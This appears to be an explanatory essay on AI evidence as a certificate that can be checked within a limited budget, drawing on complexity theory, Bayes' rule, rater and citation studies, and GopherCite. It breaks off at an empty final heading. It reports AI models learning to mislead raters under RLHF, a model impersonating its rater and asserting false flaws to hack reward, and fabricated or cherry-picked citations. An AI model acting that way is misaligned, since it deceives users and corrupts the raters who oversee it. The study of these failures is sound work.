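# Evidence as a certificate that can be checked within a limited budget

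## Evidence, raters and a limited time to check

An AI system that answers a difficult question often supplies evidence, such as links to sources, quotations, a calculation or a chain of reasoning. The person or program judging the answer usually has much less time than it would take to read all of it. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, gives an exact account of evidence that a weak checker can confirm without trusting whoever supplied it. That account provides a standard for judging the evidence that AI systems supply.

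A contractor might have ten minutes to grade a language model's report on a water company's finances, which makes forty factual claims and gives a source for each. That is fifteen seconds a claim, roughly enough to open a link and see that a page loads. If a real check takes two minutes, the contractor can check only five claims and has to grade the other thirty-five on some other basis, such as how careful the report looks.

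The model here is the prover, the party that makes a claim and supplies evidence for it. The verifier is the person or program that checks the evidence, without taking the prover's word for anything and with less time or skill than the prover has. The contractor is also a rater, because the contractor's verdict is used to score or train the model. The ten minutes are the verification budget, the limit on what a verifier can spend on one claim, which here is the claim that the whole report is reliable. This budget can be measured in minutes, items read or questions asked.

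Ten minutes is a plausible figure, even a generous one. Google contractors who audited chatbot answers, on subjects from medication doses to state laws, had deadlines as short as three minutes, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in OSNews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked, underpaid*. Others get longer, such as a freelance reporter, described by Nieman Lab, who reviews real chat histories in 30-minute blocks and scores the responses with a rubric. In September 2026, it emerged that several of the thousands of contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost the job for using AI to do it, according to 404 Media reporting cited in Schwartz (2026), *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*.

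Raters' verdicts affect more than the report they judge. AI companies collect them in bulk for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use, according to the AI Now Institute's *America Already Has an AI Underclass*. Developers usually train a second model to predict which answers raters will score highly, then adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. The first model becomes more accurate if accurate claims raise the score, but it also learns to give longer lists of links if those do, whether or not anybody opens them. After enough rounds, this training fits the prover to the raters' habits, including bad ones, even if nobody intends to deceive.

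How much of a report escapes checking depends on a few quantities, which *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economics paper on AI output and the people who evaluate it, puts into a formula. Let m be the share of the checking that a program can do at any volume, V the human time available, G the number of items and κ the human time that each item needs. The share of the checking that gets done is then

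min{1, m + (1 − m) · V / (κG)}.

The paper applies this to whole occupations, but it also fits a single report. Suppose the report has forty claims, a program does a fifth of the checking, say by confirming that every link works, and the human part takes two minutes a claim. V is then 10 and κG is 80, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 10/80 = 0.3. If the model writes eighty claims, which takes almost no extra effort, the share falls to 0.25. The paper notes that a low share does not make the unchecked claims less reliable.

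Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this gap to widen, because computing power keeps lowering the cost of producing work while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. They argue that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first to succeed commercially because a user can check them in seconds. But a prover can reduce the work of checking a claim, sometimes by an enormous factor, by supplying the right kind of evidence.

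### Certificates

In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls being asked in a high-school mathematics contest to factor 8051 in five minutes without a calculator. Pomerance had time to try every possible divisor up to the square root, about 90, but spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, started dividing too late, and missed the problem. The trick was to see that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

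Suppose a prover claims that 8051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. A verifier who is given the factors 83 and 97 can check the claim with one multiplication. Without them, a verifier who divides by each prime in turn fails 22 times before reaching 83. The check is the same whether the prover used a trick, tried divisors for an hour or guessed. Pomerance says much the same of factoring in general: anyone can easily check that d is a factor of n, so one can do without a theorem that the method for finding d always works. The saving is much greater for larger numbers. In 1984 a Cray supercomputer took 32 hours to split the 76-digit number 2²⁵¹ − 1 into its five factors, but checking their product takes four multiplications.

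Complexity theory turns this into a definition. Write x for a claim and w for a piece of evidence, and let R(x, w) be a test that either passes or fails. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, defines the class NP through such tests. Let L be the set of true claims of some kind, for instance all true statements of the form "n is composite". L belongs to NP when there are a fixed number k and a polynomial-time test R such that, for every x,

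x is in L if and only if some w with |w| ≤ |x|ᵏ makes R(x, w) pass.

Here |x| is the length of x in symbols, and polynomial time means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. A w that passes is a certificate, or witness, for x. The length of w is limited because a verifier cannot read evidence that is too long. With this limit, the whole check takes time polynomial in the length of the claim.

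For composite numbers, Cook's test is that w lies strictly between 1 and x and divides x. One factor is enough, because the verifier can find the other by division. The range requirement is easy to overlook, but without it 1 × 8053 would pass as evidence that 8053, a prime, is composite.

P, the companion class, holds the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time without evidence. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* describes P and NP as "easy to find" and "easy to check". Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The factoring example slightly overstates the need for a certificate, because compositeness is also in P. A fast algorithm can recognise a composite number, so a verifier with a computer does not need 83 and 97 to learn that 8051 is composite. Cook reports that finding the factors is unlikely to be possible in polynomial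 time. A contestant with a pencil and five minutes would still benefit from the certificate.

### Completeness and soundness

What should one require of a procedure for proving things efficiently? Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, answer that it should be possible to prove a true theorem, impossible to prove a false one, and quick to verify the proof, however long the prover took to come up with it. The first two requirements have become standard under the names completeness and soundness:

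- Completeness: if x is true and the prover supplies honest evidence, the verifier accepts with probability at least c.
- Soundness: if x is false, then for every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most s.

With an NP certificate and a verifier who makes no mistakes, c is 1 and s is 0. Goldwasser and colleagues needed probabilities because the verifier in what they called an interactive proof can also toss coins and question the prover. Either condition is trivial to meet alone, since a rater can get perfect completeness by passing every report or perfect soundness by failing every report.

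The words "for every prover" matter most. Completeness requires only one good prover, so somebody who knows that 83 × 97 is 8051 must be able to get the claim that 8051 is composite accepted. Soundness covers every possible prover, including those with unlimited computing power, whatever strategy they use. The verifier therefore does not need to trust the prover or know how it works. If a prover falsely claims that 8053 is composite, it can offer a million pairs of numbers, cite textbooks or argue eloquently, and the test will still fail each time because no two smaller numbers multiply to 8053.

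A rater under training pressure needs a guarantee that holds for every prover. The rater's accuracy on last month's answers is an average over the answers the model happened to give then. Training changes the model in whichever direction raises the score, so the old average describes answers that the model no longer gives. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, raise this problem for language models that act as judges. Such judges agree well with human preferences overall, but they favour answers based on position and length, and they favour their own answers. A prover could exploit any of these biases. Training will never produce most of the conceivable provers, but nobody can list in advance the ones it will produce, and with a bound that holds for all of them the verifier doesn't have to guess.

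Both conditions allow the verifier to reject evidence for a true claim. If the prover offers 81 × 99 as evidence that 8051 is composite, the verifier rejects it because the product is 8019, even though 8051 is composite. The failed check shows only that this evidence does not establish the claim. The definition does not require a prover to demonstrate that a false claim is false.

### When the verifier is a person

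Polynomial time is a loose standard that describes how work grows as inputs get longer. A program that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial, but Cook observes that it could never run on an input of length 10. A rater has a fixed number of minutes for one document, and a check that any computer does instantly can take longer than that by hand. Multiplying two 38-digit numbers by the school method takes 38 × 38 = 1,444 single-digit products. At three seconds each, these take about 72 minutes, not counting the additions. The certificate is still valid, but a rater with ten minutes needs either a program to run the check or a different certificate.

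People also make mistakes, unlike the classical verifier, which is an algorithm. Zhang and colleagues say that a person can easily compare two entries in a conference schedule, but verifying a long proof in a single pass may take more attention, knowledge or time than the reader has. In their protocol, a verifier who runs out of budget rejects the claim. This protects soundness but reduces completeness, because true claims that take too long to check are rejected along with false ones. A rater who has to fill in a score sheet may not be able to reject, and the thirty-five unchecked claims about the water company are then scored on how they look.

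The larger change is that the claims are in ordinary language. Everybody agrees on what would establish "8051 is composite". "The conference schedule has no conflicts" becomes testable only after someone has listed the requirements (no speaker in two rooms at once, no room with two talks at once) and specified which records to compare them with. Nobody can list the requirements for "The schedule is convenient" until someone decides for whom it should be convenient. Zhang and colleagues limit their theory to statements with a definite, decidable truth value. Some of the forty claims in a financial report will probably fall outside it, such as the claim that the company has managed its debt prudently. A rater can check the debt figures behind that claim but must still decide whether the company was prudent.

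### Evidence to check and evidence to impress

Suppose one of the forty claims is that the company's accounts contain an addition error. The model could write that the five regional figures on page 62 add up to 418 million while the printed total is 481 million. A rater can check this in perhaps half a minute by opening page 62 and adding the five numbers. If every total in the accounts is correct, no page reference will pass this check.

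The model could also write that a detailed review of the accounts, using standard forensic methods, found material inconsistencies in the totals. That sentence gives the rater nothing specific to check, and a model could write the same sentence about accounts with no errors. It is persuasive evidence, meaning that it raises belief through features that a false claim could also have. A confident tone, technical vocabulary, length and many citations can all raise belief in this way.

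Such features are sometimes informative. Among writers who have no reason to try to impress the reader, careful presentation may well accompany careful research, so a rater with fifteen seconds has good reason to consider it. Training on ratings tends to weaken this connection, because a model can learn the presentation without doing the research. In experiments, human fact-checkers have accepted convincing explanations of wrong answers.

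An explanation may or may not count as evidence. A model's account of how it reached an answer may not match its internal computation, which the user cannot inspect. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask instead whether the user can check the explanation's premises, its individual inferences, and the consequences that would follow if the claim were true. Follow-up questions that only ask for clarification may help the user decide what to check next, but the replies do not count as evidence in their protocol.

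Whether a citation counts as checkable depends partly on the rater's time budget. A rater who opens the link and finds the passage can check the claim. At fifteen seconds a claim, the rater can only see that most of the forty links in the water company report are there. Those links can impress the rater but can't help them judge the claims, because a model can attach a link to a false claim as easily as to a true one.

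## What raters lose when evidence can only persuade

A rater should be moved by a piece of evidence only so far as it turns up more often with true claims than with false ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, makes this exact. For evidence E,

odds that the claim is true, given E = odds beforehand × P(E | true) / P(E | false).

Suppose a rater judges 200 answers, half of them true, and has time only to notice whether each one looks polished. Of the 100 true answers, 80 look polished, as do 40 of the 100 false ones. Polish is twice as common among true answers, so seeing it moves the odds that an answer is true from even to two to one. The rater should therefore believe a polished answer with probability 80/120, or 2/3, and an unpolished one with probability 20/80, or 1/4. Passing the polished answers and failing the rest gets 140 of the 200 right, compared with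 an average of 100 from guessing.

Now a developer trains the model on these verdicts until 95% of its true answers and 95% of its false ones look polished. The ratio drops to 1, so a rater should again give a polished answer a probability of 1/2 of being true. A rater who keeps passing polished answers now passes 95 of the 100 false answers instead of 40, and accuracy falls from 70% to 50%. The share of answers that pass rises from 60% to 95%, so a developer who looks only at the ratings will think the model is much better.

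By contrast, a check might pass 90% of true claims and, whatever the prover does, at most 10% of false ones. A true claim is then at least 9 times as likely to pass as a false one, so a rater who starts at even odds should be at least 90% confident in a claim that passes. Making false claims more appealing cannot push this ratio below 9, because the 10% is a soundness limit.

All three figures assume that half the claims are true. The 2/3 also assumes that the rater knows how polish correlates with truth in answers that nobody has yet tuned to the rater's taste. The drop to 1/2 assumes that training leaves the model no more accurate than before. If training made 70% of the answers true, the rater's belief in any answer would be 70%, polished or not. The 0.9 assumes that the rater carries out the check correctly and that the prover supplies honest evidence for true claims. It also depends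 on the share of claims that are true. If only one claim in ten is true, a pass guarantees a belief of only 1/2.

### Links that few people open

For seven weeks in 2025, visitors to a public website put their own questions to pairs of anonymous chatbots with web search and voted for the answer they preferred. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues analysed the votes in *Search Arena* (2025). For about 800 conversations, they had a language model split each answer into claims and decide whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They fitted a statistical model that predicts votes from differences between the two answers. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. In the usual logistic form of such models, an answer that was one (normalised) unit ahead on either would win an otherwise even contest about 57 times in 100. Contradicting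 citations had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational, so answers with many loose citations may have won for other reasons. Votes also show which answers users liked, not necessarily which were true. Still, a developer who trained a model on these votes would probably reward irrelevant links almost as much as supporting ones.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 303 participants asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some one and some five. The citations were either search results for the answer or links drawn at random from other people's questions. Mean trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the last two did not differ significantly. After adjustment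 for demographics, citations from search results raised trust by 0.394 points and random ones by 0.268 less, or about 0.13, so people did react to bad links. The paper's abstract reports that even random citations raised trust, but 0.13 points is small when individual ratings had a standard deviation of more than two.

Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, under 10%, and a "check" only meant hovering the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. When they hovered over random citations, their mean trust was 7.55, statistically no different from trust in answers without citations. The experiment measured only trust, so it can't show how often the extra trust was a mistake.

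Other experiments find that sources help people tell correct claims from incorrect ones. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, a 2026 study of chatbots that analyse records of events in order, citations that linked each claim to the steps behind it raised the perceived accuracy of correct claims and lowered that of incorrect ones, compared with no explanation. The paper also cites an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which clickable web sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones.

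### Explanations that are convincing but wrong

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared the two kinds of help. Participants judged facts that a model had extracted from science articles, about 30% of them deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer. Both the paragraphs and the explanations saved time. People given the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those given the full article, but people given the explanations caught fewer errors, even though the model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead of justifying it.

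In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied readers who had no means of checking a model's answers. They gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve. Each participant judged eight answers from a model, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements. When participants saw only the answer, they accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. When they also saw an explanation arguing for the answer, they accepted 74.0% of the right answers and 58.0% of the wrong ones. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, they accepted 67.7% of the right answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones.

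The one-sided explanations appear to have been somewhat informative in Palod and colleagues' data, though the researchers call them persuasive but not informative. Dividing the two acceptance rates gives a ratio of 1.11 for the bare answer, 1.28 with a one-sided explanation and 1.44 with arguments on both sides. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. With 25 people in each group, the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% amounts to about four extra judgements, so the study is too small to settle whether a one-sided explanation does net harm. It does suggest that much of the effect of such an explanation is to make people more willing to say yes.

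### Training against the rater

Nobody had optimised the answers in these experiments against the people judging them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when answers are optimised this way. They trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, which predict human ratings. The "task-specific" one was trained on verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the "general" one on chatbot users' preferences. The programming model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

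Thirty-five evaluators then judged the models' answers, with three minutes for each and the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience judged the models' programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
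| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance when there are two choices. Evaluators still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly more time than before on the programs, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained models invented more convincing quotations, and their faulty programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models misled people far less.

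The result became a standard citation for the danger of training on human approval, but the experiment had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that, on the question task, the reward model never saw the passage. The model in training saw a passage cut so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. They re-ran the general-reward version with the full passage and a newer base model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign of reward hacking, where reward rises while real quality falls. They did not repeat the human study or re-run the other two versions. They still accept the general risk, and say that optimising for users' feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems.

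Given this criticism, the original figures are a poor guide to ordinary training. The question task also resembles the polish example, because a reward model without the passage could judge an argument by little except how it sounded. But the missing text can't be the whole explanation, because when Chandna and colleagues withheld it again while keeping the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and reward hacking still did not return.

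In a more recent experiment, both sides saw the whole problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker model as its only rater. In the baseline, where the model faced the rater alone, accuracy climbed to about 73% and then declined while reward kept rising. The rater's verdicts became less accurate, although it could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model earned high reward for wrong answers through habits such as using authoritative language, declaring the problem flawed, and inserting remarks that impersonated the rater. By 30% of the way through training, the impersonation appeared about 90% of the time.

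The rater's written evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and grew more superficial. Mathematical solutions are about as easy to check as evidence gets, so the problem was that the rater stopped checking. Kenton and colleagues also tried making the model set out its work in short numbered steps, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. The evidence that training makes raters less reliable is now better for model raters than for people.

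### Model judges and the look of a source

Invented citations are a good test of a model judge because they take little effort to write. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave judges a plain correct answer and a wrong one with fabricated references and institutional names. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, about the same as guessing. The questions were not too hard, since the three judges scored 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8% on questions from the same collection when the wrong answer was phrased assertively and the right one hesitantly.

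A warning about fake authority raised the scores on invented citations to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%. But only wrong answers had citations in this test, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%, even though it would have been useless when the citations were real.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, did include valid evidence for comparison. They showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and varied how one source presented its figure. In one version an analyst reported customer retention from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. For a rate of 75%, the standard formula gives

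2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 points, so the reported interval is nearly sixty times too narrow. Shown the claim alone and asked to review its statistics, all six models nearly always identified this flaw, though they were much worse at a subtler one in a marketing example. In the discussion, impossible statistics still added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did.

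Some models endorsed the source even after questioning its statistics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about half of the 29% of reasoning traces where it questioned the retention figure. Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist naming the exact tests to run. Where the checklist reduced trust in impossible statistics, it also reduced trust in valid ones. A rater who becomes more suspicious of everything accepts fewer false claims and fewer true ones, and may be no better at telling them apart.

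Official-looking records can be similarly persuasive. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked LLM judges whether answers cited internet standards that newer documents had replaced. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of the cited standard and the newer document, and in some runs also a line from a register that was missing half the replacements. Of 24 outdated citations that the register wrongly listed as in force, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 without the register line and 1 with it. GPT-5.5 dropped from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9 and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0.

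The line was weak evidence that a document was current. It read "in force" for every current document and for half of the others, a ratio of 2, the same as for polish before training. The judges did not know how much was missing, so the line should have shifted their verdicts only slightly, but two of them almost stopped flagging documents. When Shah and colleagues headed the same line as an unverified note from an automated tool, the other judges except Gemma recovered most of their catches, but false alarms also returned.

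A judge's stated reasons may not reveal any of this. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels describing an answer as recent or as an expert's work shifted judges' verdicts, but the judges' written explanations almost never mentioned the labels.

Many cues have little effect, however. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, attached real and invented citations to true and false claims and tested seven models. Journal prestige made a negligible difference. On false claims, invented citations lowered the error rates of three models by 6.5 to 13.9 percentage points, as if the citations had prompted a closer check. Three others did slightly worse and one hardly changed. On true claims, invented citations raised error rates in all seven, by 3 to 22 points. Pradhan and Goley likewise found that out-of-place technical jargon had almost no influence. These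 results are useful for choosing a judge today, but they offer less protection against training, where many cues can be tried and only one has to work.

### When appearances are informative

Raters have reason to consider appearances, since polish was worth a ratio of 2 before training. Pradhan and Goley grant that it is reasonable to give more weight to a source with a sound method, but the models failed to compare the numbers with the method.

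A cue stays informative as long as faking it costs more than the fake earns. Suppose a prover gains B when a rater accepts a claim, and producing the cue costs c₁ for a true claim and c₂ for a false one. If c₁ < B < c₂, producing the cue is profitable only when the claim is true. An honest bookkeeper can produce consistent accounts with little work because the figures already exist, while a forger has to invent hundreds of figures that fit together. Reputation raises the cost of faking further. If an accountant would earn 1,000 pounds from a false signature but has a 2% chance of losing a career worth 500,000, the expected loss is 10,000 pounds, so the signature is good evidence even to somebody who cannot read accounts.

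Training on ratings removes this protection when a model can produce the cue as easily for false claims as for true ones, the rater rewards it either way, and no later discovery takes the reward back. A language model can invent a citation for a false claim as easily as for a true one, and it has no career to lose. The closest equivalent is a lower score, which it receives only if somebody detects the fake before the rating is used in training. Raters whose own ratings aren't used in training also lack this protection if the model learned from other raters with the same habits.

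Even then, persuasion has to be an easier way to get a high score than being right. In the re-run by Chandna and colleagues, a model that could read the passage became much more accurate. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics model also improved at first, perhaps because better solutions were the easiest way to raise its score until they became hard to find.

A developer can restore some of the deterrent to faking citations by having raters check them. Suppose an undetected fake citation earns one point, and raters open one link in twenty, chosen after the model has answered. Faking then has a negative expected score if the penalty for a detected fake is more than 19 points, because 0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19. Raters who don't open the links could again treat citations as evidence, but only because other raters check some of them.

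## What a verified quotation proves and what it leaves open

Opening a link is only the start of checking a citation. The rater still has to find the relevant passage, and a prover can save that time by quoting it. Suppose the water company report claims that the company cut its leakage by 12% in 2025. As evidence, the model links to the company's annual report and quotes page 31: "leakage fell by 12% over the year". To get from those words to the claim, a rater has to establish five things:

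1. The annual report exists.
2. The quoted words appear in it.
3. Read in context, the words entail the claim.
4. The annual report is reliable on this subject.
5. Nothing that the model left out overturns the claim.

A program can do the first two steps with very little computation. Together they amount to a certificate in the strict sense, but only for the narrower claim that this document contains these words. The other three steps, which connect the words to the company's pipes, take judgement.

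### From the link to the claim

For the first step, a program requests the link and records whether a document comes back, which takes about a second. A prover can get a false claim past this step by supplying the document along with the citation. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court filings with AI-invented material, describes lawyers suing the airline Avianca who cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court and opposing counsel challenged them, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The verifier therefore has to look for the document somewhere the prover does not control. A Kansas court rule, Shawnee County District Court's *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, makes this explicit by requiring filers to check AI-written text using printed law reports, traditional legal databases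 or "other reliable means".

Existence checks can also reject genuine sources. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of research agents on biomedical questions, the first count of invented citations was more than ten times too high because the checking program treated temporarily blocked requests as missing records.

The second step is a text search. It needs the full text, which may be behind a paywall or exist only as a scan. The search should ignore a different line break but catch a missing "not". A prover can avoid the search by paraphrasing. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a court filing did not exist, then filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. Both versions would have passed an existence check because the cases were real. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

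In the third step, somebody has to read the text around the quotation. Suppose the full sentence on page 31 is "In our northern region, leakage fell by 12% over the year." The quotation, which starts at "leakage", is verbatim but does not support a claim about the whole company. The prover chose where to start it, and a text search cannot detect that the choice was misleading. A program can display the surrounding paragraph. If reading it takes 30 seconds, the contractor can check 20 of the 40 claims in ten minutes, instead of five at two minutes each. Anyone who reads only that paragraph will miss qualifications that are further away, such as in a table heading or a definition at the front. A model can do the reading instead, but even the best automatic checkers get roughly a fifth of these judgements wrong.

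Suppose the model narrows its claim to the northern region, so that the quotation supports it. The fourth step is to ask whether the company's annual report is a reliable source on leakage. Much of the leakage is underground, so the company has to estimate it and has a reason to prefer low estimates. A rater who knows something about the industry might look for an outside audit of the figures. That could take ten minutes, but the rater needs to do it only once for each source. If the forty claims rest on six documents, six judgements cover all of them. A false claim can still pass, because even good sources contain errors.

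The fifth step has no natural end, because however much a rater reads, something unread could still overturn the claim. Suppose a note on page 88 explains that the company changed its method of estimating leakage during the year, and that under the old method the northern region's leakage fell by only 2%. The quotation would still pass the first four steps. A rater who read the whole annual report would find the note, but another problem might be in a letter from the regulator or a correction published a year later.

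In practice, people replace this step with a narrower one that does end. Lawyers look up a decision in a citator, a service that lists later cases that overrule or question it. With a similar list, a rater can confirm that nothing on it overturns the claim, which is useful if the list is nearly complete. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, a register with large gaps misled the judges.

### How much a selected quotation is worth

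Suppose each study of a medical treatment has an 80% chance of finding a benefit if the treatment works, and a 5% chance of finding one by luck if it doesn't. A favourable result from a single study, chosen before anyone knew its outcome, is then 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't.

Now suppose twenty independent studies exist and the prover quotes a favourable one. If the treatment works, there will almost certainly be one to quote. If it is useless, the chance of at least one is

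1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The ratio is therefore only about 1/0.64, or 1.6. With a hundred studies, it is very close to 1. The quotation may be identical in each case, and its source may be a careful study in a good journal. To judge how far the quotation should shift their beliefs, raters need to know how many studies there were and how the prover chose among them, and the quotation does not contain that information.

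The web is so large that, for a widely discussed claim, a search engine can often find a page that supports it whether or not it is true. Verifying a quotation usefully rules out that it was invented, but does little to prevent someone from choosing only pages that support the claim.

### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early DeepMind system built around quotations of this kind. Its model was trained to answer each question with a short claim, the title of a web page and one passage from that page. The system sent the question to Google Search and gave the model long extracts from the results. It then generated up to 64 candidate answers and picked the one that a reward model, trained on human ratings, scored highest.

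A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, choosing among possible continuations. Once GopherCite had opened a quotation, the software allowed only continuations that matched the retrieved page, which guaranteed that the quotation was verbatim. The first two steps were therefore complete before a rater saw the answer. Without the constraint, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after brief training.

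Raters then judged whether each answer was "plausible" and whether it was "supported". An answer was plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply, and supported if the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true" without extra information. One answer claimed that strawberries have seeds on the outside because they are the only fruit that does. Its quotation supported the claim, but the claim was not a plausible explanation. Another answer gave a precise date for an event in a poem, which was plausible but unsupported because the quoted verse did not contain the date.

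On 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, raters found 80% of the best system's answers both plausible and supported. Human-written answers with human-chosen evidence scored 83.5%. Correct answers paired with a random sentence from the right article scored 3.5%, so raters were not approving answers just because they came with a quotation. On 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, the best system scored 67%.

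Menick and colleagues also let the system reply "I don't know" when the reward model's score was low. Declining about 30% of questions raised the scores on the remaining questions to 90% and 80%. For the 115 factual questions, that means the system declined about 35, of which roughly 20 would have had good answers and 15 bad ones. This is the usual trade of completeness for soundness, on fairly good terms.

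Raters judged the quotation and its title without reading the page, so the third step checked the passage without its context. One well-rated answer said that microwaving food "might actually promote nutrient retention". The quoted passage limited this to "some cases", but raters marked the answer as supported even though it left that out.

The fourth step was also missing, as the results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out common misconceptions, show. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. In a separate rating, people who saw reference answers but no quotations judged only 22.2% truthful and informative, about the same as the 21.2% for the original model, which gave no evidence. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and accurately quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn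 houses with controversial books, and supported this with a quotation about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

Raters' comments suggest that they knew these answers were not literally true, so clearer instructions might have closed part of the gap. Menick and colleagues see a deeper problem in requiring a quotation. Few people have written that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so the model can easily find a passage to support the false answer but not the true one. They also considered restricting the system to trusted sources, but no list would cover every claim of interest, and even Wikipedia contains errors.

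### Citations from current systems

Search and research agents now usually cite pages that exist, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3 to 13% of the web addresses that leading commercial systems cite are fabricated. The paper also notes that benchmarks that test whether citations support their claims assume the pages exist, which makes the systems look more reliable than they are. For example, if 10% of links are fabricated and 90% of the rest support their claims, only 81% of all citations do.

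Support is the weaker point. In a 2025 benchmark that the same paper describes, the share of citations whose page supported the claim ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On a 2026 set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. In *OpenBioRQ*, almost every citation existed, but 15.9% of the 4,649 real ones did not support their claims. A model judged this from titles and abstracts alone, so it may have failed some citations whose support was in the body of the paper.

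In *L-MARS*, Yuan and Wang (2026) found a much larger gap when they asked GPT-5.4-mini fifty multiple-choice questions about recent law. With its built-in web search, the model got 90% of the answers right, and only 1.2% of its claims cited an unreachable page, but the cited page fully supported only about 23% of its cited claims. A simpler pipeline, which searched first and then had the same model draft an answer from the results, also got 90% right, with about 75% of its cited claims fully supported. The web-search answers were mostly true claims whose certificates failed, and a careful rater would have had to reject most of them.

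These labels also came from a model, and when people relabelled a sample, their agreement with it fell short of the threshold that Yuan and Wang had set in advance. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a fifty-point gap between two systems with the same checker is hard to attribute to the checker alone. On a separate set of bar exam questions, they added a program that replaced unreachable links, which cut the share of unreachable links from 2.4% to 0.9% but did not clearly improve overall citation quality.

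Summarizing a document that the user supplies is an easier test, since the source certainly exists and the model has its text. Models still add material that the document does not support. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites the company Vectara's leaderboard, on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5 to 19.2% in October 2026. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, did better than all four at 5.6%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 12.1%, did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 7.0%. Hobbs and Hinson sell a fact-checking product, but the figures are Vectara's. General progress in AI evidently has not removed the need to check the third step.

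### Fabricated citations in court

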